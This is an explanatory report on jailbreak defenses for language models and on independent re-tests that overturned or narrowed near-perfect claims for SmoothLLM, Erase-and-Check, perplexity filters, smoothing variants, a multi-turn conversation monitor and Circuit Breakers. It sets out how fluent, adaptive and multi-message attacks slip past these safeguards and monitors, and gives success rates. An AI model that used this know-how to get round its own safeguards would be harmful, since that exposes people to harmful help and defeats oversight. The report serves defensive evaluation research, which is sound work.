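# Near-perfect jailbreak defenses after independent re-evaluation

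## What a jailbreak defense claims and how the claim is tested

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give harmful help it would normally refuse, such as directions for making a weapon or running a fraud. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but users can sometimes get an answer by rephrasing a request, encoding it or setting it in a fictional scene. A jailbreak defense is anything a developer adds to prevent this.

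Papers usually summarize a defense's strength as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works. Many published rates are close to zero, but outside testers have since found much higher rates for some of the same defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve defenses, most of which had near-zero rates in the papers that introduced them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. How much a reported rate shows about a defense depends on what the testers counted and how hard they tried to break it.

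### Where a defense sits

A defense can act at any of several stages between a user's message and the model's answer. The simplest kind changes the prompt, the text that the model reads. The developer adds standing instructions about harmful requests, or a program rewrites the user's message before the model reads it. A developer can also change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior, by training it further on examples of attacks together with the refusals it should give. Other defenses work on activations, the temporary numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes. Software can watch these for patterns that accompany harmful content, or the developer can train the model so that such patterns break up when they appear. Developers can also add classifiers, separate and usually smaller models that check the incoming message, the outgoing answer or both,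 and block what they flag as harmful.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) distinguishes system-level defenses, such as classifiers, which leave the model itself unchanged, from model-level defenses, such as safety training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights also gets whatever protection the training added, but can run the model without its classifiers, so claims about a classifier in effect apply only to a hosted service.

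Any defense can reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from an industry and academic consortium. They add that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Evaluations therefore need to report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks, alongside the attack success rate.

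### From responses to a rate

To measure an attack success rate, a tester sends the defended model a set of harmful requests, each in one or more versions altered by an attack. A judge, which can be a person or another model, marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The tester can then calculate the rate from these marks in more than one way.

Suppose a tester tries each of ten attacks once on each of ten harmful requests, which produces 100 responses. The judge marks four of them as successes, each on a different request. Attack C works twice, attacks F and H work once each, and attack A, which the tester ran first, never works.

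| What the tester counts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on which the first attempt worked | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Attempts that worked | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Requests on which the single best attack worked | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Requests on which any attempt worked | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The defense and the responses are the same in every row. If all four successes had been on one request, the rate per attempt would still be 4%, but the rate per request would drop from 40% to 10%.

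Published papers use all of these conventions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the usual figure is the share of attack goals achieved, although its name suggests a share of attacks. Maple and colleagues instead judge and count single responses. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define their rate ambiguously and leave its computation out of the released code, so a reader cannot always tell which row of the table a number belongs to.

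Under the any-attempt count, the success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a comparison in which researchers credited their own attack with a rate of 89% and a rival with 31%, but had drawn 392 responses per request for their own attack and only one for the rival.

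The formula is an idealization, since some requests almost never succeed and others succeed easily, but the effect still appears in experiments. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put fifty harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. A language model acting as judge found no successes when they took one answer per request, but it found at least one success for half of the requests when they took 100 answers each, though some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant. The score also depends on the judge. In the same study, one family of attacks scored 96.0% when a program only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model assessed how specific and convincing the answers were.

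A model may also give harmful answers when nobody attacks it. Maple and colleagues tested eight models with downloadable weights and found unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain harmful prompts and 18.65% of attacked ones. The attacks account for only the difference of 7.57 percentage points, so the second figure alone overstates their effect.

Many papers draw their requests from one of two public collections, AdvBench or HarmBench. AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 of them text-only, and includes a trained classifier to judge most of the responses.

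### Static, held-out and adaptive attacks

In a static test, the tester replays a fixed set of attacks that were designed without the defense in mind. Static tests take few resources, are easy to repeat, and let testers try the same attacks on different defenses. However, a developer can prepare a defense for those specific attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that it is extremely easy to build a fragile defense that stops any one particular attack. Maple and colleagues keep their attack set unpublished partly for this reason.

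A held-out attack is one that the builders set aside while developing and tuning the defense, and used only to test it. The result gives some idea of how the defense handles unfamiliar attacks, but not attacks designed to beat that particular defense. Held-out requests are a separate precaution. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 harmful requests, which it calls behaviors, for testing and forbids developers to tune on them. This keeps developers from training on the test requests, but they may still have tuned the defense against the attacks used with those requests.

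An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimizes against the particular defense under test. The attacker studies how the defense works, tries an attack and revises it based on the result, either by hand or with an automated search. Papers on defenses often report results against automated attacks that optimize their wording, but Nasr and colleagues object that researchers typically run these attacks with modest computing power and without adapting them to the defense. An automated attack that doesn't take the defense into account may miss a weakness that a person would find quickly.

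### What the attacker can see, spend and know

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The two main kinds of access are white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker sees the model's weights and internal states, and can calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues split the black-box case further, because some interfaces return the probabilities the model assigned to possible words and others return only the finished text. An attacker can use the probabilities to tell whether a failed attempt came close.

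The attacker budget is the number of queries, or the amount of computing, money or time, that a test allows. Budgets vary by orders of magnitude. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends one message, receives one response and cannot build on it. Nasr and colleagues cite a common gradient-based attack that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce one short piece of text. In their own tests, they gave the attacker ample computing power to find out whether a defense could be effective at all. They argue that nobody should credit a defense with deep computational security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

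Stricter limits on the attacker can also be reasonable, because a company that hosts a model can limit queries and close suspicious accounts. A defense that makes each successful attack take a lot of effort may be worth having, but its authors then have to state the limit as part of their claim.

Attackers also differ in what they want. Some need a single answer, while others look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so that they don't have to find a new one for each request. Tests set different thresholds for "most", so two reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak may be based on quite different standards.

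In an 1883 article on military ciphers, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Security engineers follow this principle, so someone testing a language model's defense assumes the attacker knows which defense is running and how it works. Attackers can learn a design from published papers or departing staff, and patient users can infer a good deal from which messages a system blocks. A cipher's owner can change a leaked key, but most jailbreak defenses have no equivalent part to replace, so a defense that relied on a secret design stops protecting the model once attackers learn the design.

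The principle does not require a developer to publish anything. It also does not make every test a white-box test, because an attacker may know from a paper exactly how a classifier works without having access to its weights.

### Prompt injection

Much of the evidence from re-tests concerns prompt injection, a related problem in which a third party plants text in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues also recognize "direct" prompt injection, in which a user's own input overrides the developer's instructions, but in this report the term means planted text unless it is labeled "direct".

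AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, places an AI agent in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software, gives it ordinary tasks, and hides hostile instructions in the data it handles. The first version combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals into 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Fixed programs check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as whether a payment was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an AI judge because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge. Scoring is more reliable here than for jailbreaks, where someone has to decide whether a text amounts to harmful help.

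Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, ten with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks. It is debatable how far results for one problem apply to the other. Developers defend against both with added instructions, further training and classifiers, and the same methods of adaptive attack worked on both. But a jailbreaking user writes the whole message, reads the answer and can try again at once, while a person who plants text in a web page controls only a fragment of what the model reads and may never learn what happened. Nasr and colleagues also note that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter has less to detect than in a request for weapon-making instructions. The failures against injection therefore reveal a good deal about the weakness of testing defenses on fixed lists of attacks, but are a poorer guide to how often jailbreak defenses fail.

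### Overturned, narrowed or held

A claim is near-perfect if the published attack success rate in the authors' main test is 5% or less. The cut-off is a convention and applies to the rate as the authors counted it, so the imaginary defense in the table above would qualify on two of its four rows.

An independent re-evaluation is a later test of a defense, designed and scored by people who did not build the defense. If a company invites outsiders to attack its system but judges which attacks succeeded itself, the test is useful but not independent. Maple and colleagues similarly want outside reviewers to verify benchmark results from retained evidence instead of relying on a developer's word alone.

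A re-evaluation can end in three ways. The claim is *overturned* if it fails within its own threat model, *narrowed* if it holds only under tighter conditions than the paper stated, and *held* if it holds as stated. Suppose a paper reports that black-box attackers succeed on 2% of requests and mentions no limit on attempts. The claim is overturned if outside testers with the same access succeed on 60% of requests and no reasonable limit on attempts brings the rate back down. It is narrowed to single attempts if the testers confirm the 2% rate for one attempt per request but reach 30% with a hundred attempts. Restricting attackers to the paper's original list of attacks does not count as a tighter condition, because real attackers can't be held to that list.

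A white-box attack on this defense would not refute its claim, because the claim does not cover attackers who can see the weights. When a paper states no threat model, whoever codes the outcome has to supply one. The fair choice is to assume that attackers have the same access as users of the defended system would and, following Kerckhoffs's principle, that they know its design.

"Held" is the least certain of the three verdicts. Nasr and colleagues stress that no experiment can prove a defense robust, since it can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed. A defense can be rated "held" after two researchers attack it for an afternoon or after a competition with 500 entrants, so readers need to know which took place.

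## Defenses that alter or filter the prompt

Some of the first published jailbreak defenses either change the user's message to try to disrupt any attack hidden in it, or look for signs of an attack and block it. They don't need access to the model's weights, so developers can add them to almost any model. RPO, a defensive text that developers attach to each prompt, is another defense of this kind and was one of the twelve that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Developers also combine random changes to the prompt with other safeguards.

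Most of these defenses were a response to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG is an automated search that adds a string of characters to the end of a harmful request and keeps revising the string until the model complies. The string usually reads as gibberish, sits in one place, and often stops working if a few characters change. Each defense below relies on at least one of these features, none of which a fluent role-play scenario has.

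Two other automated attacks recur in the tests, and both produce readable text. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request until the target answers. AutoDAN refines jailbreaks that people wrote by hand.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on the observation that GCG's strings are brittle. Without a defense, the attack worked on 98% of harmful requests against Vicuna, an open model, and 51% against Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the added string could bring both rates below 1%.

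An attacker's added string could be anywhere in a message, or absent, so SmoothLLM alters the whole message. It makes *N* copies and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing a consecutive run. The model answers every copy, and a judge program marks each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them; otherwise it returns one of the others.

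When Robey and colleagues replaced scattered characters and used more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% of requests on both models. This near-perfect claim applies to optimized strings. Against PAIR, the same defense only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also multiplies the number of answers the model must generate and makes ordinary answers worse. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with twenty copies and 5% of characters changed.

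Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which it can't compute through random character changes, so they optimized strings against a smoother stand-in for the defense and then used them on the real one. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats this result unchanged. However, the attack still searched for a gibberish suffix, so the test shows little about attackers who write fluent text.

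### What the SmoothLLM certificate proves

SmoothLLM also comes with a certificate, a mathematical proof that a defense works against every attack of a specified kind. The proof depends on a property called *k*-instability. Suppose adding a string *S* to a harmful request makes the model answer it. *S* is *k*-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* characters of *S* are changed, and works whenever fewer are.

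Suppose the message has *m* characters, of which *s* belong to the added string, and the defense replaces *r* randomly chosen characters in each copy. Write C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance α that a single copy stops the attack is the chance that at least *k* of the replaced characters fall within the added string:

α = Σ C(*s*, *i*) · C(*m* − *s*, *r* − *i*) / C(*m*, *r*), summed over *i* from *k* up to the smaller of *r* and *s*.

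(The full version includes a small correction, because a random replacement sometimes equals the original character.) The defense succeeds if at least half of the *N* copies stop the attack, which has probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) · α^*t* · (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed over *t* from *N*/2, rounded up, to *N*.

The average attacked message for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. Changing 10% of the message replaces 16 characters. If the attack breaks once eight characters of the string have changed, a single copy stops it a little under 80% of the time, and a vote over ten copies about 99% of the time. If the attack breaks only after 17 changes, 16 are too few to stop it, so α and the certified probability are both zero.

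A fluent jailbreak resembles the second case. For example, a request that sets a harmful question inside a story has no added string to separate from the rest, so the whole message has to be treated as *S*. Replacing 16 scattered characters then produces a story with typos, which the model can still follow. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees protection only if the attack is *k*-unstable for a small enough *k*. This attack isn't, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

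The condition is doubtful even for GCG. Strictly, it fails if a second, quite different string also works on the same request, but random changes will practically never produce that string. A more serious problem is that altered strings sometimes keep working. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) measured attack success on Llama 2 and Vicuna as they changed more characters, and found a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop to zero. For scattered replacements against GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. For consecutive replacements, the fitted rate was still about 9.7% after ten changes.

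They therefore propose a weaker condition, under which an attack with at least *k* changed characters still works with probability at most ε. This multiplies the lower bound on α by (1 − ε). Their formula also corrects an apparent misprint in the original, which uses the number of replaced characters instead of the length of the added string. In their worked example, six changed characters, an ε of 5% and ten copies are enough for a certified success rate of 95%.

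The old condition assumes that altered attacks always fail, which is too optimistic, though Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it "overly conservative". Their version is more realistic, but it requires estimating ε from known attacks on a particular model, so the result no longer covers every possible string. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters and assumed an attacker who does not adapt to the defense.

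### Erase-and-Check

Unlike SmoothLLM, which tries to damage the added string, Erase-and-Check tries to remove it. The method, described in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), uses a safety filter that labels text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a limit of *d* tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system blocks the message.

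The certificate follows almost directly. Let *P* be a plain harmful request and *a* any string of at most *d* tokens added to its end. One of the shortened versions removes exactly *a* and leaves *P*. If the filter recognizes *P*, the procedure must therefore block *P* + *a*, whatever *a* contains. Across a collection of harmful requests,

detection rate on *P* + *a* ≥ the filter's detection rate on *P*, for every *a* of length at most *d*.

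Kumar and colleagues only had to test the filter on requests with no attack added to certify the defense. A filter built from Llama 2 recognized 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. A smaller DistilBERT classifier, trained on other AdvBench requests, recognized all of 120 test requests, though a later audit gives this figure as 99%. When the defense deleted up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%.

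Only the DistilBERT result meets the 5% cut-off for a near-perfect claim. Both figures measure detection by the filter, so a model might still refuse some of the requests that get past it. In another of the paper's experiments, an optimized twelve-token string made the bare classifier miss every harmful request. The guarantee covers that string, because Erase-and-Check also checks the request without it.

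The proof assumes that deleting a short ending recovers an intact harmful request. In a fluent jailbreak, the harmful aim may run through the characters, the setting and the instructions, and deleting the last 20 tokens leaves most of them in place. The theorem still applies if the whole message counts as *P* and *a* is empty, but it then guarantees only that Erase-and-Check detects such messages at least as often as the filter alone. The certified 92% comes from plain requests, so it doesn't show how often the filter detects fluent jailbreaks.

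Kumar and colleagues extended the method to strings inserted anywhere in a message, and to tokens scattered through it. The number of versions to check grows quickly, roughly as *n*^*d* for up to *d* scattered tokens in a message of *n* tokens. With the small classifier and at most six scattered tokens, checking one message took about 28 seconds. Removing a story of several hundred words this way is infeasible.

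Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), who developed a rival defense, re-tested Erase-and-Check on 50 harmful requests in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. On Vicuna, attacks prepared against the undefended model succeeded on 0% of requests with GCG, 10% with PAIR and 2% with AutoDAN. When PAIR and AutoDAN targeted the defended model directly, their success rates were 28% and 60%. Neither result contradicts the theorem, because PAIR rewrites the request and AutoDAN surrounds it with other text.

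In the re-test, Erase-and-Check also reduced the usefulness of answers more than the original paper had suggested. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to an older model's 86.9% of the time without a defense and 62.8% of the time with Erase-and-Check. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to false refusals.

### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens it is

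exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose evenly among 1,000 tokens. Ordinary prose scores far lower.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 messages produced by GCG. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A perplexity cut-off alone did not work well, because computer code, mathematics, foreign languages and very short prompts can also score high. They therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, since GCG's messages tend to be long as well as high in perplexity. On test data it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. It missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people.

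The method depends on attacks looking statistically unusual, a limit that Alon and Kamfonas stated. Their 1% figure, quoted without the 23 misses, implies a much broader claim than they made.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters at about the same time. They scored both whole prompts and windows of ten tokens, to catch strange passages inside longer ordinary text. Across five models, at most 1% of GCG's messages passed either filter. They also tried an adaptive attack that searched for strings that would both jailbreak the model and have low perplexity. Doing both was difficult, but the best variant they report still succeeded on 52% of requests, and 32% of its messages passed the windowed filter. The filters blocked 6% to 9% of harmless prompts on average, which Jain and colleagues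 consider too many for a filter that discards what it flags.

Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's resistance to the weak text optimizers then available and left open whether better ones would appear, which they later did. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) reports that two other researchers broke perplexity detection with a simple change to the attack text. Attack designers had meanwhile begun to treat low perplexity as a standard requirement, according to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024).

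*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same split in tests on Google's Gemini models. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text, although these were prompt injections, not jailbreaks. Windowed scores still contain some information. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) notes that fluent optimized attacks can match ordinary text over a whole prompt but still cause local spikes. Its detector looks for a sustained rise because a single spike does not prove an attack.

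### Rewriting instead of scrambling

SmoothLLM's random typos damage harmless requests along with attacks. Two follow-up methods keep the vote but try to give the model readable text.

Semantic Smoothing, from the team that re-tested Erase-and-Check, uses a language model to rewrite each copy of the message. It uses seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. A small trained network selects which to use for each message. The defended model answers the rewritten copies, and the system takes a majority vote as before.

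The team included Robey and others who developed SmoothLLM, so its tests of that defense are not independent, but it openly reports the defense's limits. SmoothLLM with scattered replacements stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna, while PAIR still succeeded on 46% of requests and AutoDAN on 56%. Semantic Smoothing lowered these rates to 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers, but it too was near-perfect only against GCG, which succeeded on 2%. Those attacks were prepared against the undefended model. When the attacks ran directly against Semantic Smoothing, PAIR succeeded on 34% of requests and AutoDAN on 42%.

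The method relies on rewriting to drop the attack and keep the meaning of a harmless request. This is plausible for gibberish, and summarizing may remove a fictional frame, but a faithful rewrite can also preserve the frame. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG messages, the added string disappeared in only 17. In the other 83, it became a readable instruction about things like tone or format.

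*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense that hides random words in each copy of the prompt and asks the model to fill the gaps before answering. If more than 60% of the words are missing, it deletes the gaps instead. With 30% of words hidden, Vicuna refused 100% of GCG messages prepared in advance and 86% of such PAIR messages, but only 68% when PAIR attacked the defended system directly. The paper's certificates apply only to classifying film reviews and news articles when an attacker swaps a few words, not to jailbreaks.

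The same paper re-tested SmoothLLM independently of its authors. At the defense's usual setting, the model refused 86% of GCG messages, which appears to leave an attack success rate of 14%, compared with the less than 1% that Robey and colleagues reported. Scoring explains at least part of the gap, because Ji and colleagues did not count a reply as a successful defense if the model only said it couldn't understand the message, even though such a reply doesn't help an attacker. They also used a different version of Vicuna. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original figure.

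Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches by scrambling each copy and then repairing it. They also derive a condition that applies to any defense with a majority vote. If the model refuses a single altered copy with probability α, then *N* copies block the attack with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*).

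With ten copies and a target of 95%, α has to be about 89%. This figure is conservative, since the exact calculation for SmoothLLM above gave 99% with an α of just under 80%. Voting only helps if the attack already fails more often than it works on a single altered copy. When the alteration leaves a fluent attack's meaning intact, α stays close to the undefended model's refusal rate. If that rate is below one half, the vote makes refusal less likely. The guarantee in the paper's title therefore depends on α, which someone has to measure for each kind of attack.

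### The August 2026 audit

The widest independent re-evaluation of these defenses is *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026). Pratap and colleagues tested the five methods above and a conversation monitor on what they call semantic jailbreaks, fluent messages that removing a short passage would not disarm. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings.

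The three researchers ran the prompts on a local workstation, using six models with downloadable weights and 14 to 35 billion parameters. Each defense used a standard configuration. SmoothLLM, for example, replaced 10% of the characters in each of ten copies of the prompt. Before looking at the results, they wrote down each defense's main assumption and the pattern they expected if it failed. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers, and three people checked a subset of its decisions. The tests produced 13,800 records, including 6,000 for the conversation monitor and 3,000 across five settings of the perplexity filter.

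The table gives attack success rates as a percentage of single-message conversations.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
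| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defense lowered the mean by more than 2.67 percentage points, and two raised it. Results varied much more between models than between defenses. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single messages, a user gains more from choosing a model that refuses well than from adding one of these defenses to a model that doesn't.

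Some detailed results fit the predictions closely. Erase-and-Check produced the same mean rate of 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of a message, even though deleting 50% removed 198 tokens on average. The perplexity detector flagged none of its 3,000 records and so missed 346 successful jailbreaks. This agrees with the misses Alon and Kamfonas reported three years earlier.

However, the means make every change look small because four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense. On those models, a defense could only leave the attack success rate at zero or raise it. For Phi-4 and Granite alone, the average success rate was 40% without a defense and ranged from 31.5% to 47.3% with one. That is still a poor result for methods whose main reported success rates were close to zero, but it is based on only two models.

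The most striking result is Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos disrupt the surface patterns the model learned to refuse but leave the meaning intact. If the effect is real, adding a defense can do harm, but the evidence is thin. The *p*-value is about 0.03, and the researchers did not correct for comparing 30 pairs of models and defenses. They call it the largest single-message effect in the study, but Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing is twice as large and much less likely to be chance (*p* < 0.001). That result is also somewhat uncertain, because 7.2% of the Self-Denoised Smoothing runs ended in errors and were not counted.

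The table also gives some indication of how much the rates vary from run to run. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block messages, so they cannot make an otherwise unchanged model more willing to answer. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. These increases probably come from randomness in the models' answers or differences in the test setup, which would make a 14-point rise less surprising.

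The judge may also have contributed. In *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), measured success also rose when SmoothLLM replaced scattered characters. The same judge sometimes labeled gibberish answers unsafe, although a manual check found that most of the answers did contain harmful content. Robey and colleagues had already warned that some judges count a confused reply as a jailbreak. Repeating the Phi-4 test with several runs per prompt and human judges would settle whether the effect is real.

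The audit was also limited by its use of static prompts, so the rates may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. It ran no control with GCG, which would have shown whether these versions of the defenses work against the attack they were meant for. The perplexity test did not use Alon and Kamfonas's two-feature classifier. For Erase-and-Check, the audit counts 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was labeled "unsafe". Under the original rule, a single harmful label from the filter blocks a message, so either "unsafe" describes something other than the filter's verdict or the audit applied a different rule.

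The audit used prompts with no removable suffix, so it does not contradict the published figures for GCG or refute either certificate. It does count against the broader descriptions published with them. Robey and colleagues had presented SmoothLLM as applicable to any jailbreak, although their own results with PAIR already showed that it was much less effective against readable attacks.

The audit's highest attack success rates came from a separate test in which attackers spread a harmful aim over four messages and a monitor checked the conversation after each one. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.10% ended in a jailbreak. The rate was 75.7% for DeepSeek, which had refused every attack made in a single message. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.11% of the conversations that ended in a jailbreak and in 15.1% of those that did not. The audit did not run the same conversations without the monitor,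 so its effect on the jailbreak rate is unknown.

It is also unclear how much of this failure is due to the original monitor, a framework by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. They had not specified how to combine evidence from successive messages, so Pratap and colleagues chose a statistic called CUSUM. It adds up a suspicion score for each message and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. The monitor stops the conversation when the total passes a threshold. CUSUM works well if the scores tend to rise during an attack, but in these conversations they did not. The scores came from a keyword search in half of the records and from a language model in the other half, but the audit reports only the combined result. A different statistic or a better scorer might have caught more attacks, so the test does not overturn the 93% defense success rate that the framework's developers reported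 on their own benchmark.

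## Defenses trained into the model or reading its activations

If a fluent attack gets past SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check or a similar defense, only the model's ordinary safety training is left to stop it. Other defenses strengthen that training or act on the model's activations. The argument for using activations is that attackers can word a request in many ways, but the internal states that produce a harmful answer may be much the same each time. A defense that targets those states would not need to recognize the wording.

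Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) turned this argument into a defense in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They were from the company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and three of them had also developed GCG. They published Circuit Breakers in June, and at least two outside groups had attacked it by the end of August.

### How representation rerouting works

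Zou and colleagues argue that a model with ordinary safety training can still produce harmful material once an attack gets past its refusal. Their main method, representation rerouting, is meant to make the internal states that lead to harmful answers unusable.

The method uses two collections of text. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful requests and answers, which the team generated with a model that had no safety restrictions. The "retain set" contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Training starts with two identical copies of the model and changes only one. Both copies read the same text, and the training program compares their activations at two layers, where each layer is one stage of the model's computation.

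Write *h* for the activations of the unchanged copy and *h*′ for those of the copy in training. On a harmful text the program tries to reduce

*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)),

and on a harmless text it tries to reduce

*L*ᵣ = ‖*h* − *h*′‖.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing *L*ₛ therefore turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it, where the maximum with zero stops the process. Reducing *L*ᵣ keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. At step *t* of *T*, the program minimizes

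*L* = α(1 − *t*/2*T*)*L*ₛ + α(*t*/2*T*)*L*ᵣ,

where α is a constant. Nearly all the weight falls on rerouting at first, and by the end the two terms count equally. The whole process takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

Llama 3, one of the two models in the main test, already refused most harmful requests, so its activations on such a request would reflect a refusal instead of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some training examples, leaving only the harmful answers. They also put refusals in the retain set so that the model would keep refusing. If an attack still gets the model to start a harmful answer, the model's activations should move into the altered region and the text should break down, often into gibberish.

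Zou and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic because the internal state behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". This central assumption concerns only the form of the attack, since the developer still has to supply examples of the harm. When the team trained separate models on single categories of harm, protection in other categories depended largely on their similarity to the training examples.

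### The original results

The main test measured the percentage of harmful requests from HarmBench on which each attack worked. The table shows some of the results. TAP-T is another automated attack that produces readable text, which is prepared in advance on a different model.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral with rerouting | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with rerouting | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
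| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Gray Swan kept the model's weights private and offered it as a hosted service.

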